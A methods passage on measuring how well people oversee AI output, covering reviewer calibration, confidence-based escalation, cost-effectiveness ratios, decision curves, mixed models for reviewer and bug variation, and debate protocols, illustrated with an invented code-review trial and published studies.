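The single adviser barely changed accuracy but made the Brier score much worse. The part of the score that depends only on accuracy, *a*(1 − *a*), rose by 0.003, so nearly all of the 0.069 increase came from people's confidence. For example, people with mainstream views who started with a wrong answer and kept it became about 20 points more confident after talking to the adviser, compared with 10 points after a debate. With debate, a little over half of the improvement in the Brier score came from higher accuracy, and the rest came from confidence that better matched whether answers were right.

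The comparison between the two protocols is weaker than these figures suggest, because the debate judges were both practised and selected. Everyone worked with the single adviser first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges started from similar scores, which suggests that they knew no more about COVID-19, but they may well have been better at weighing arguments.

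The confidence scale, which ran from 0 to 100, is also a problem. Rahman and colleagues classed ratings below 40 as low confidence, but read as a probability, a rating of 30% means the person thinks the other answer is more likely. Participants who used low numbers probably just meant "I'm not sure", which may be part of why both groups began with scores worse than 0.25.

### Confidence when reviewing AI-written code

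Unlike a debate judge, who has two cases to weigh, an engineer checking a coding agent's work usually sees only a finished program that seems to run. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with an agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. In the billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements.

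| Task with a hidden defect | Participants who fixed it | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Merging class times | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance lists | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment status | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Class tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Member billing | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Success ranged from 8% to 75%, while average confidence varied by no more than 0.7 points. Participants failed to fix the defect 43 times, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of defects, up from 28%, but their confidence hardly changed and did not predict their success any better.

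Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.9 points higher on the one they fixed. Time was also informative. Participants spent 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

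A five-point scale doesn't give a Brier score or ECE, so the study is evidence of poor discrimination but doesn't measure how overconfident people were in percentage points. It also had no arm without the agent, and programmers might be just as confident about bugs in code written by a colleague.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 for both. Some assertions came with an explanation written by a language model. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. Accuracy was 54% with these explanations and 63%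 without any, though that difference could be due to chance.

Help can also make confidence a better guide to which assessments to trust. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) studied 11 radiologists and an AI model, each working with and without support from the other. Their high-confidence assessments were on average 16 percentage points more accurate than their low-confidence ones without support, and 33 points more accurate with it.

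### Sending doubtful verdicts to someone else

Jain and colleagues accepted their model's confident verdicts and left the rest to people, and *Careful Judge* (2026) uses a similar rule. The company could likewise accept its engineers' verdicts above a confidence cutoff and escalate the rest to a senior colleague.

To see how well this would work, an experimenter can sort the verdicts from most to least confident and plot accuracy against the share accepted. Suppose the engineers in the invented trial had also stated their confidence, with these results:

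| Share of verdicts accepted, most confident first | Unassisted accuracy | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (48 verdicts) | 92% | 75% |
| 50% (96 verdicts) | 83% | 73% |
| 75% (144 verdicts) | 75% | 71% |
| 100% (192 verdicts) | 69% | 69% |

Both arms have the same overall accuracy, but the unassisted engineers are much better at judging when they are right. If the company wants at least 80% of accepted verdicts to be correct, it can accept the more confident half of the unassisted engineers' verdicts and escalate the rest. Even the most confident quarter of the assisted engineers' verdicts falls short of 80%. These results depend only on how the verdicts rank by confidence, so scaling down overconfident ratings would not improve them.

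Comparing the arms at the same share of verdicts accepted is fairer than using the same confidence cutoff, because an overconfident arm would have more verdicts above the cutoff. However, the left end of the curve is noisy, and the 75% accuracy for the assisted arm's most confident quarter has a standard error of about 6 points even if the reviews are independent. Accuracy also counts missed bugs and false alarms equally, so the company should draw a separate curve for approvals, where a confident mistake sends a bug to customers.

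Reviewers also have to use enough of the confidence scale. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) distinguishes a confidence score's ability to rank cases from the range of cutoffs it offers. If engineers only ever report 90% or 95% confidence, the company can accept all verdicts, only the 95% ones, or none.

A better confidence signal lets fewer errors through when the same share of cases is escalated to people. In *Knowing What You Know* (2026), a model processed business transactions and people checked the 20% with the lowest confidence. Using the model's ordinary confidence score to select these transactions, 36.3% of its errors got through, compared with 29.1% using a separate, better calibrated estimate of whether the model could answer correctly.

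Escalation also requires someone who can correct the errors that are escalated. When Xu and colleagues used confidence to choose between an AI model's answer and people's, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for their study to detect reliably. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones. On the deception-detection tasks, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The company could face a similar problem if its senior engineers use the same assistant, since they may accept the wrong suggestion that misled the first reviewer.

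## Adjusting for time, money and the cost of errors

Any comparison of oversight protocols should count the time reviewers spend reading, the time a senior engineer spends re-checking doubtful verdicts, and the time someone spends investigating mistaken reports. It should also count the AI assistant's fee or computing bill, the training people need to use it, and the losses from faults that nobody catches.

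This last cost is the hardest to measure. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that lets programmers release some changes after an AI-assisted review of their own work, without waiting for a colleague. Meta traced no defects to these changes, but programmers later withdrew 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The new process therefore looks harmless if errors are counted as traced defects, but it may have nearly doubled the rate of bad changes if they are counted as withdrawals. Meta did not choose the changes at random, so the two groups may also have differed from the start.

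The assistant in the invented trial saves 6 minutes per review, or 100 hours over 1,000 changes. If 50 of those are buggy, it also brings about 6 extra bugs found and 119 extra false alarms, as calculated earlier. Whether it saves time overall depends on how long a false alarm takes to clear:

| Hours per 1,000 changes | Unassisted | Assisted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | 500 | 400 | −100 |
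| Total, if a false alarm takes 40 minutes | 579 | 558 | −21 |
| Total, if a false alarm takes 60 minutes | 619 | 638 | +19 |

The break-even point is 100 hours divided by the number of extra false alarms, or about 51 minutes per extra false alarm. Fees and training time can also reverse a narrow result. If the assistant costs $2 per review and an engineer's hour costs $100, the fees for 1,000 reviews equal 20 hours of work, nearly all of the saving in the 40-minute case. Training each of the 24 engineers for two hours would add a one-time 48 hours.

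### Cost per extra bug

At 60 minutes per false alarm, the company spends 19 more hours and finds 6 more bugs, so each extra bug costs 3 hours. Health economists call this the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio:

cost per extra bug = difference in cost / difference in bugs found

The same arithmetic works when help saves time but lowers quality. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies it to an experiment in which consultants worked on a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Per task, the group with GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes but gave 0.245 more wrong answers, which works out to 47 minutes saved for each extra wrong answer. The AI was worth using only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than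 that.

The company can first discard any protocol that another beats on both cost and quality. The next table adds the option of releasing everything unreviewed and two protocols in which a pair of unassisted engineers review each change separately. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a false alarm takes an hour to clear and that the two engineers' mistakes are independent.

| Protocol, per 1,000 changes | Bugs found | Total hours |
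|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 |
| One unassisted engineer | 25 | 619 |
| One assisted engineer | 31.25 | 638 |
| Two unassisted engineers, either can object | 37.5 | 1,223 |
| Two unassisted engineers, both must object | 12.5 | 1,015 |

The last protocol finds fewer bugs than one unassisted engineer and takes longer, so the company can drop it. The other four form what economists call an efficient frontier, meaning that any protocol that finds more bugs than another also takes longer.

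Using one unassisted engineer per change is still a poor choice. Catching the first 25 bugs takes about 25 hours each, while adding the assistant catches 6 more at only 3 hours each. Assisted review is therefore better than unassisted review unless catching a bug is worth less than about 20 hours, in which case the company would do better not to review at all. Adding a second person makes sense only if catching a bug is worth much more, because going from one assisted engineer to two unassisted ones takes 94 hours per extra bug. The figure is probably higher in practice, since two engineers tend to miss the same bugs.

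### When ratios mislead

The number of extra hours per extra bug is unstable when two protocols find nearly the same number of bugs. If the assistant added the same 19 hours but found only half a bug more per 1,000 changes, the ratio would be 38 hours per bug. It would be −38 hours per bug if the assistant found half a bug fewer, and undefined if there were no difference.

Negative ratios are also ambiguous. At 40 minutes per false alarm, the assistant saves 21 hours and finds 6 more bugs, a ratio of −3.5 hours per bug. An assistant that wasted 21 hours and found 6 fewer bugs would have the same ratio.

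Maddila and colleagues compared two ways for a model to infer what a programmer had wanted from a change. The more elaborate one processed 6.4 times as much text. It raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.844 to 0.860, but lowered recall from 0.887 to 0.876. The added cost per unit of improvement is therefore positive if improvement is measured by F1 and negative if it is measured by recall. With only 121 changes, both differences could well be due to chance.

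"Bugs found per hour" is flawed in a different way because it rewards shallow review. In the invented trial, unassisted engineers would find one bug per 20 hours of reading, and assisted engineers one per 13. Someone who skimmed each change for three minutes and caught a tenth of the bugs would find one per 10 hours, the best rate of the three, but would miss 45 of the 50 bugs.

Lijo measured how detection grows with effort, using an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs against company filings. In briefs with one wrong figure, the reviewer caught the error 32% of the time with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Using one lookup gives the highest detection rate per lookup but misses 68% of the errors.

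Choosing a depth of review also requires weighing missed errors against review time. Lijo counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. If 30% of briefs contain an error, the average total per brief is 125 minutes with one lookup, nearly all of it from missed errors, and 27 minutes with nine. If only 2% contain an error, one lookup gives the lowest total, 11 minutes.

People who have less time also become more lenient. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application do less searching, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid.

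### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit avoids the division. It values the extra bugs and subtracts the extra cost:

net benefit = value of catching a bug × extra bugs found − extra cost

If catching a bug is worth 40 hours and a false alarm takes an hour to clear, the assistant's net benefit is 40 × 6.25 − 18.75, or about 231 hours per 1,000 changes. This formula still works when the number of extra bugs is zero or negative. *Cost-Effectiveness of a Home Based Intervention for Secondary Prevention of Readmission*, a study of heart patients, describes net benefit as preferable whenever the ratio is negative or the 95% interval for either cost or effect includes zero. The company's result meets the second condition, because the interval for extra bugs would run from slightly below zero to 13 even if all its reviews were independent.

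Medical researchers use another version of net benefit to judge tests, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For code review it would be

net benefit = (bugs found − *w* × false alarms) / changes reviewed

where *w* is the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the harm of a missed bug. The weight comes from a threshold probability *p*, the chance of a bug at which a change is only just worth investigating, and equals *p*/(1 − *p*). As *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, a doctor who treats patients once their risk reaches 5% is treating a missed disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

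A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold for each protocol, and also for the two simplest policies, acting on every case and acting on none. In the invented trial, the best option changes as follows:

| A missed bug is as bad as | Option with the highest net benefit |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 false alarms | Release everything |
| 5 to 19 false alarms | Unassisted review |
| 19 to 38 false alarms | Assisted review |
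| More than 38 false alarms | Investigate every change fully |

The formula leaves out reviewing time, which is a serious omission here. If we count the 100 hours that assistance saves, and a false alarm takes an hour, assisted review beats unassisted review when a missed bug is at least as bad as 3 false alarms. Without counting the saved hours, the threshold is 19 false alarms.

### Uncertainty about cost and quality together

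Errors in the cost and quality estimates are related, because one overtrusting engineer can raise both the number of bugs found and the number of false alarms. Two separate confidence intervals would not show this relationship.

The usual solution is the bootstrap. The company would draw 24 engineers at random from its 24, allowing repeats, and recalculate the differences in cost and in bugs found. It would do this thousands of times. *Cost-effectiveness of chronic fatigue self-management versus usual care*, for example, generated 3,000 such pairs of results. The share of pairs with a positive net benefit estimates the chance that the help is worth its cost. *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* describes how to plot that chance against the value of a unit of effect, as a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve.

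A rough version for the invented trial treats the reviews as independent and the time saving as exact, with an hour per false alarm:

| Value of catching a bug | Chance that the assistant is better than unassisted review |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 88% |
| 40 hours | 94% |
| 100 hours | 95% |

The chance of a net benefit never goes above about 96%, because placing a higher value on each bug doesn't help if the assistant doesn't find more bugs. If each bug is valued at 40 hours, the 95% interval for net benefit runs from a loss of 66 hours to a gain of 528.

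In 2023 Vickers and co-authors pointed out that decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain that benefit is. The company could therefore be right to buy even if the interval includes zero. The uncertainty matters instead for deciding whether to pay for a larger trial first.

### Equal time or equal budget

Engineers in the invented trial stopped reading when they were satisfied, so the arms differ in reading time as well as in assistance. An equal-time design would give every review 30 minutes. Any difference in recall would then come from the assistant and not from how long people read.

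An equal-budget design gives both arms the same money, and the unassisted arm can spend its share on more reviewing. If an assistant costs as much as a second engineer, the fair comparison is between one assisted engineer and two unassisted engineers. More people can be a strong baseline, as in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, where pooling unaided participants' exam answers raised accuracy by 9 points. Sometimes using two people is already the existing practice, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial covered in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, which compared AI-supported reading with double reading.

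The company's assistant does well against unassisted review when both get the same number of hours. If each false alarm takes an hour, using the assistant takes 19 hours more than unassisted review, which is enough time for a second engineer to review about 37 changes. Those changes would contain about two bugs, and the first engineer would already have found one. The second engineer would therefore find another half a bug on average, compared with the 6 extra bugs found with the assistant.

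*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses a simulation to compare ways of reviewing food benefit cases at equal staff time. US states can double-check some cases before paying. A statistical model can rank cases by risk, but staff must still search each one for errors. A language model could instead flag specific discrepancies. Under the main assumptions, review based on risk scores alone costs about seven times as much as review that combines the scores with AI flags.

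Much of that advantage comes from what the simulation assumes about AI. Checking each flag takes 5 minutes, 80% of flags identify real errors, and staff correct 80% of those, so each corrected error takes about 8 minutes. Searching one part of a file takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time when there is an error. If one file in ten had an error in that part, each correction would take an average of 200 minutes. The advantage persisted across a wide range of assumptions, but Chohlas-Wood notes that AI's ability to find these errors remains largely unproven.

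### Measured time in systematic reviews

*AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner et al., 2025) compared two ways of extracting data from 63 studies for six ongoing systematic reviews, which collect and combine all the studies on a medical question. People either did all the work themselves or verified data that a version of Claude had extracted first. The AI-assisted method got 9.0% of items wrong, against 11.0% for people alone, with similar rates of major errors (2.5% and 2.7%). It also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. When assistance saves time without reducing accuracy, reviewers can compare the methods without weighing errors against time.

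The same line of work led to CESAR, a study run with Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) explains that CESAR borrows its design from adaptive platform trials. Several tools share one control group, and researchers can add or drop tools without restarting the study. This suits AI tools, which may be out of date before an ordinary trial ends.

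*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* (Gartlehner) describes a plan to compare people working alone with partly and fully automated versions of three tasks in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The tasks are screening abstracts, screening full articles and extracting data. The researchers measure time from the start of a task until someone has verified the output, so the time recorded for the automated versions includes the hours people spend correcting the AI.

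The researchers drop a screening tool if its recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% interval is below 95%. They based these limits on a survey of what users expect. Speed isn't part of these rules, so a tool can't make up for missing relevant studies by being fast. The sample is small and the analysis will be descriptive. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of the institutions behind the work, invested in Nested Knowledge, which makes one of the two tools. Cochrane planned to have results in the latter part of 2026.

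### How many human judgments a debate needs

*Debate is efficient with your time*, a theoretical paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), calculates how little a judge needs to read when one AI writes out every step of a computation and another points to a single step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. The number of bits the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, because most of the reading is to find out which step to check. For an input of a million bits, the judge needs only about 20 queries.

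This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the researchers leave testing with real models as an open problem. A query is also only one bit, while a person might need an hour to judge one step of a real argument.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) studies arguments built from many smaller claims that people must judge. In its example, a claim is true if most of the papers in a field support it, and an AI called Alice says two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she lists as supporting it do not support it. An opponent who checks one paper from her list at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her. Eleven such checks would catch her about 96% of the time.

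If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one error could overturn it, and her opponent would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues' protocol makes her lose if she relies on an argument this fragile. When each paper's status depends on further claims, the number of human judgments needed multiplies. With three levels like the first example, one run of the debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 64. About 190 runs, each ending in one human judgment, would catch it 95% of the time. Checking everything could take nearly a million judgments if each claim rested on 99 others. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

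### Whether to use a single score

An experimenter could reduce every protocol to one number by assigning a weight to each kind of error. Lijo refuses to choose these weights because a wrong figure in a board memo matters more than a wrong colour on a slide, and any default would impose the researcher's values on the reader.

Rare disasters are an even bigger problem. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 missed bugs lose the company 10 hours each and the other one loses it 100,000 hours. The average loss is then 110 hours, and 100 of those come from that one bug. The best choice on the frontier above is to release changes unreviewed if the company leaves that bug out of the average, but to have two engineers review each change if it includes it. A trial with 24 planted bugs can't show how common such disasters are or whether the assistant would prevent them.

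But the company is using weights even if it doesn't write them down. If it assigns one assisted engineer to each change, it is acting as though catching a bug is worth between 20 and 94 hours. Lijo's answer is to publish the break-even value and let readers compare it with what catching a bug is worth to them. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* similarly recommends plotting results for a range of reasonable exchange rates, since the right one is subjective. Minimum standards like CESAR's are also weights, and extreme ones, because under them no amount of saved time can make up for a recall of 79%.

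## Variation among reviewers and among tasks

The invented trial's 12.5-point rise in recall is an average over 24 engineers and 24 bugs, and other engineers or bugs would have given a different average. To find out how different, the company has to separate the ways people and bugs vary. A good design removes some of this variation from the comparison, but the rest limits the trial's precision.

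### Four sources of variation

Some engineers find more bugs than others, with or without help, and some bugs are harder to find. Engineers also differ in how much they gain from the assistant, since one may check every suggestion and another may accept them all. The assistant also works better on some bugs than on others. For example, it might always flag a loop that stops too early but never flag a missing permission check.

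A mixed model has a term for each of these. It combines fixed quantities, such as the average effect of assistance, with random ones that differ from person to person or from item to item. The version here follows Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. For engineer *i* and bug *j*,

*Y*ᵢⱼ = μ + τ*x*ᵢⱼ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + (*u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ)*x*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

*Y*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the engineer finds the bug and 0 if not. μ is recall averaged over the two arms, and τ is the average effect of assistance, the estimand. *x*ᵢⱼ is +½ for an assisted review and −½ for an unassisted one, so moving from one arm to the other adds exactly τ. (Judd and colleagues use +1 and −1, which makes their effect half the difference between the arms.) The other terms average zero, and each has a standard deviation, invented here for the company's trial:

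| Term | What it stands for | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| *a*ᵢ | How much better this engineer is than average | 15 points |
| *b*ⱼ | How much easier this bug is than average | 25 points |
| *u*ᵢ | How much more this engineer gains from help | 10 points |
| *v*ⱼ | How much more help achieves on this bug | 20 points |
| *e*ᵢⱼ | Everything else about this one review | 39 points |

Statisticians call *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ random intercepts, and *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ random slopes or random treatment effects. Because *Y* can only be 0 or 1, analysts usually use the same sum to model the logarithm of the odds of finding the bug. A model in percentage points is easier to follow and works well enough when recall is near 50%.

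The last term includes both luck and any special fit between an engineer and a bug, as when an engineer who once wrote billing software reviews the billing change. Such fit can account for much of the variation. Judd and colleagues cite a study in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences among raters accounted for 15% of the variation and differences among faces for 26%, but individual raters' tastes for particular faces accounted for 33%.

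### What cancels when everyone and everything is in both arms

An engineer who is 15 points better than average, and who does half of their reviews in each arm, raises recall equally in both. The difference between the arms stays the same. A very hard bug likewise lowers recall equally in both arms if it gets as many assisted reviews as unassisted ones. So *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ cancel, leaving

variance of the estimated effect = σᵤ²/*R* + σᵥ²/*B* + 4σₑ²/*N*

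Here each σ is the standard deviation of the term in its subscript, *R* is the number of reviewers, *B* the number of bugs and *N* the number of reviews of buggy code. For the company, the variance is 10²/24 + 20²/24 + 4 × 39²/192, or about 52.5. The standard error is its square root, 7.2 points.

Other designs with the same 192 reviews do worse, because skill or difficulty no longer cancels:

| Design | Standard error of the difference in recall |
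|---|---|
| Every engineer and every bug in both arms | 7.2 points |
| Each engineer in one arm, every bug in both | 9.5 points |
| Every engineer in both arms, each bug in one | 12.5 points |
| Each engineer and each bug in one arm only | 13.9 points |

Treating all the reviews as independent gives 7.1 points for every design. This is nearly correct for the first row, but only because the variation that cancels happens to be about as large as the variation the formula ignores. For the last row, 7.1 points is about half the correct figure.

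The company's design differs slightly from the one in the first row. Its computer assigns changes at random, so one bug might get five assisted reviews and three unassisted ones, and some of that bug's difficulty would then affect the comparison. Having the computer give every bug four of each would prevent this without requiring more reviews.

### Assigning whole reviewers to one arm

Sometimes each reviewer has to stay in one arm, for example because using the assistant might change how people review without it later. Results from the same reviewer resemble each other, and with this design the resemblance no longer cancels when the arms are compared. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between reviewers. With the standard deviations above, ρ is about 0.1.

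The design effect is the factor by which this clustering increases the variance of an arm's average:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of items each reviewer checks. If 12 engineers work in each arm and each reviews 8 buggy changes, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. The 96 reviews in an arm then carry as much information as 96/1.7, or about 56, independent ones.

Each additional review from the same engineers adds less information. With 80 buggy changes each, an arm would have 960 reviews but only as much information as 108 independent reviews. However many changes they reviewed, the 12 engineers could never provide more information than 12/ρ, or 120, independent reviews. This formula accounts only for clustering by reviewer, so it ignores the variation shared by reviews of the same bug.

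### A floor under the standard error

When every reviewer and every task appears in both arms, adding reviews reduces only the last term of the variance formula. Suppose each of the 24 engineers reviewed all 24 bugs, half of them with help. That would triple the number of reviews to 576 and lower the standard error from 7.2 to 5.6 points. Even if the last term were zero, the standard error would still be √(10²/24 + 20²/24), or about 4.6 points, so the 4.1 points given by the formula for independent reviews is impossible with these engineers and bugs.

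At that floor, the 95% interval around a 12.5-point gain would run from about 4 to 21 points. The company would know almost exactly how much the assistant had helped these engineers with these bugs, but it would still be unsure how much the assistant would help its other engineers or with other bugs. Four fifths of the remaining variance comes from differences among the bugs.

Experiments often have many participants and few items. Judd and colleagues mention a meta-analysis of research on judging deception in which studies had an average of 80 participants but only 12 targets to judge. In their experience, many researchers assume that enough participants will make any study precise.

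### Whether the bugs are a sample

All of this depends on treating the 24 bugs as a sample from a larger collection. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that language researchers were failing to do this with words. They compared, say, how quickly people read two types of word, averaged over the words, and analysed only the differences among people. The result could hold for new people but not for other words of the same types. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

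The company could make the same mistake. Suppose the assistant made no difference on average across all bugs, but its effect varied by 20 points from bug to bug. In any set of 24 bugs, the average effect would typically be about 4 points above or below zero. If 250 engineers reviewed all 24, an analysis that accounted only for differences among engineers would give a standard error of little more than 1 point. Its 95% interval would exclude zero in more than half of trials, when it should do so in 5%. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found similar problems by simulation. In extreme cases, analyses of this kind produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should have.

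Clark proposed analysing the data twice, once by people and once by words, and combining the results in a statistic called min *F*′. In effect, this adds the squared standard errors of the two analyses. Many researchers instead only required both analyses to show an effect. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that this is not strict enough. Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the argument to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) and recommended a mixed model, which accounts for variation among both people and items in a single analysis.

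Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, replied that Clark's remedy is often unnecessary. According to Schuurman (2011), they argue that researchers don't usually pick items independently at random. If researchers match the items across conditions, or rotate them so that each appears in every condition, analyzing the results by participant is enough.

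Rotating items removes *b*ⱼ, so this reply is right about difficulty. But it doesn't remove *v*ⱼ, the variation in the effect of help across items, which causes the floor. Raaijmakers and colleagues' advice is therefore safe only if help works about equally well on every item. That is unlikely for an AI assistant, which is right about some items and wrong about others.

Even when the model treats bugs as a sample, its standard error covers only the variation expected between sets of 24 bugs planted the same way. It doesn't cover the difference between planted and natural bugs.

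### When the full model can't be fitted

Software fits a mixed model by searching for the values that best explain the data, and sometimes the search fails to converge. This is a common complaint about Barr and colleagues' 2013 recommendation to include every random term that the design allows.

*Parsimonious Mixed Models* (Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) argues that when a mixed model fails to converge, the cause is usually that the model is too complex for the data, rather than a fault in the search algorithm, so researchers should simplify the model. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) adds that unnecessary terms make real effects harder to detect even when the model converges.

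Each of the company's engineers reviews only four buggy changes per arm, so an individual's apparent gain has a standard error of about 35 points from chance alone. If all engineers really gained the same amount, their apparent gains would have a standard deviation of about 35 points. If their real gains had a standard deviation of 10 points, that figure would rise only to about 37. A sample of 24 engineers is too small to distinguish these two cases.

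But a variance may exist even if the data can't reveal it. If the company dropped both random treatment effects because of a convergence warning, its standard error would fall from 7.2 to about 5.9 points, even though the trial would be no more precise. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) questions whether non-convergence is good evidence that terms are unneeded. It also lists ways researchers deal with the warning, including removing terms at random and ignoring it.

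Another option when the full model fails to converge is a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a stated range of plausible values for each variance and updates it with the data. In *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016), the standard software converged on one dataset only after the researchers had removed every source of variation except differences in participants' average responses. A Bayesian version of the full model converged and showed variation in every term they had removed.

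Bates and colleagues would answer that a Bayesian model can also be too complex if its starting ranges are vague. The company has so few reviews that the estimated variances would depend mostly on the starting ranges. Estimating them this way is still better than assuming they are zero, provided the company publishes the starting ranges and shows how the interval changes with them.

It also helps to decide, before seeing the results, what to do if the model fails to converge. *Social learning of emotion and its implication for memory* preregistered a plan to try other search algorithms first, then drop the random slope for an interaction, and finally drop slopes that seemed to contribute very little. Judd and colleagues generally favour the full model, but if it fails to converge, they would also drop complicated interactions that probably don't exist.

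### Methods from radiology

Radiologists have dealt with the same problem for decades in multi-reader multi-case studies, where several readers interpret the same scans with and without a new aid. But their usual outcome, the area under the ROC curve, describes a whole set of scans, so a single scan has no value to put into a mixed model.

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz solved this in 1992 by calculating how much each scan contributes. For each reader in each arm, the analyst computes the area with all *n* scans, then again with one scan left out. The scan's pseudovalue is

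*n* × area with all scans − (*n* − 1) × area without this scan

If the area is 0.800 with 100 scans and 0.798 without one of them, that scan's pseudovalue is (100 × 0.800) − (99 × 0.798), or 0.998. The analyst repeats this for every scan, then analyses the pseudovalues as if they were ordinary scores, with both readers and scans as random terms.

Obuchowski and Rockette's 1995 method keeps one area under the ROC curve for each reader in each arm and models how the errors in these areas are related, since everyone reads the same scans. If some scans suit the aid particularly well, the areas for two readers who both use it will tend to be too high together, so their errors will be more closely related than those of a reader with the aid and a reader without it. The method adds this excess to the uncertainty, which sets a lower limit that more readers can't reduce, as in the mixed model. Later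 work showed that the two methods give essentially the same answer when both estimate errors by leaving out one scan at a time.

Resampling avoids most of the modelling. The bootstrap the company used for its cost comparison redraws only engineers, so its intervals apply only to the 24 bugs in the trial. The company could instead draw both 24 engineers and 24 bugs with replacement, keeping the reviews that pair a drawn engineer with a drawn bug. However, this counts the variance from the last term of the model about three times, which makes the interval much too wide in a trial where that term is the largest.

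One correction is to run three bootstraps, over engineers, over bugs and over individual reviews. Adding the variances from the first two and subtracting the third counts each source of variation roughly once. Two-way clustered standard errors do the same with formulas instead of resampling. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used them to allow for variation among both radiologists and patients. Any of these methods can be unreliable with few engineers or few bugs, because each uses a couple of dozen examples to estimate how much a whole population varies.

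### How differently people respond to help

Variation among reviewers is also worth studying because an organisation would like to know whether a protocol works for everyone or only for some. An early example is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which 21 human judges answered 47 questions about stories they couldn't read, with the help of either a debate between models or a single consultant. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, though the models, mostly GPT-4-Turbo, are long out of date.

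Accuracy also varied less among judges under debate than under consultancy. Judges differed about as little as in debates when the consultant argued for the correct answer, but some did far better than others when it argued for the wrong one. Khan and colleagues found a smaller difference between the protocols in how much accuracy varied among questions.

Some of the extra spread is due to chance. Each judge gave about 23 verdicts under each protocol, so even equally skilled judges would have had different scores, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points if their underlying accuracy was 88% and 8 or 9 points if it was 78%. The researchers had also chosen the 21 judges from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their answers well, so an unselected group would probably vary more. Still, it makes sense that people differ most in how they handle bad advice,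 because accepting good advice takes no particular skill.

Yu and colleagues studied a much larger group, 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of finding in chest X-rays. Most read 30 cases with an AI model's predictions and 30 without. The other 33 read 60 cases both ways, with two weeks between sessions so that they would forget the cases. The outcome was how far the radiologist's stated probability of a finding was from the average probability given by five specialists, on a scale from 0 to 100.

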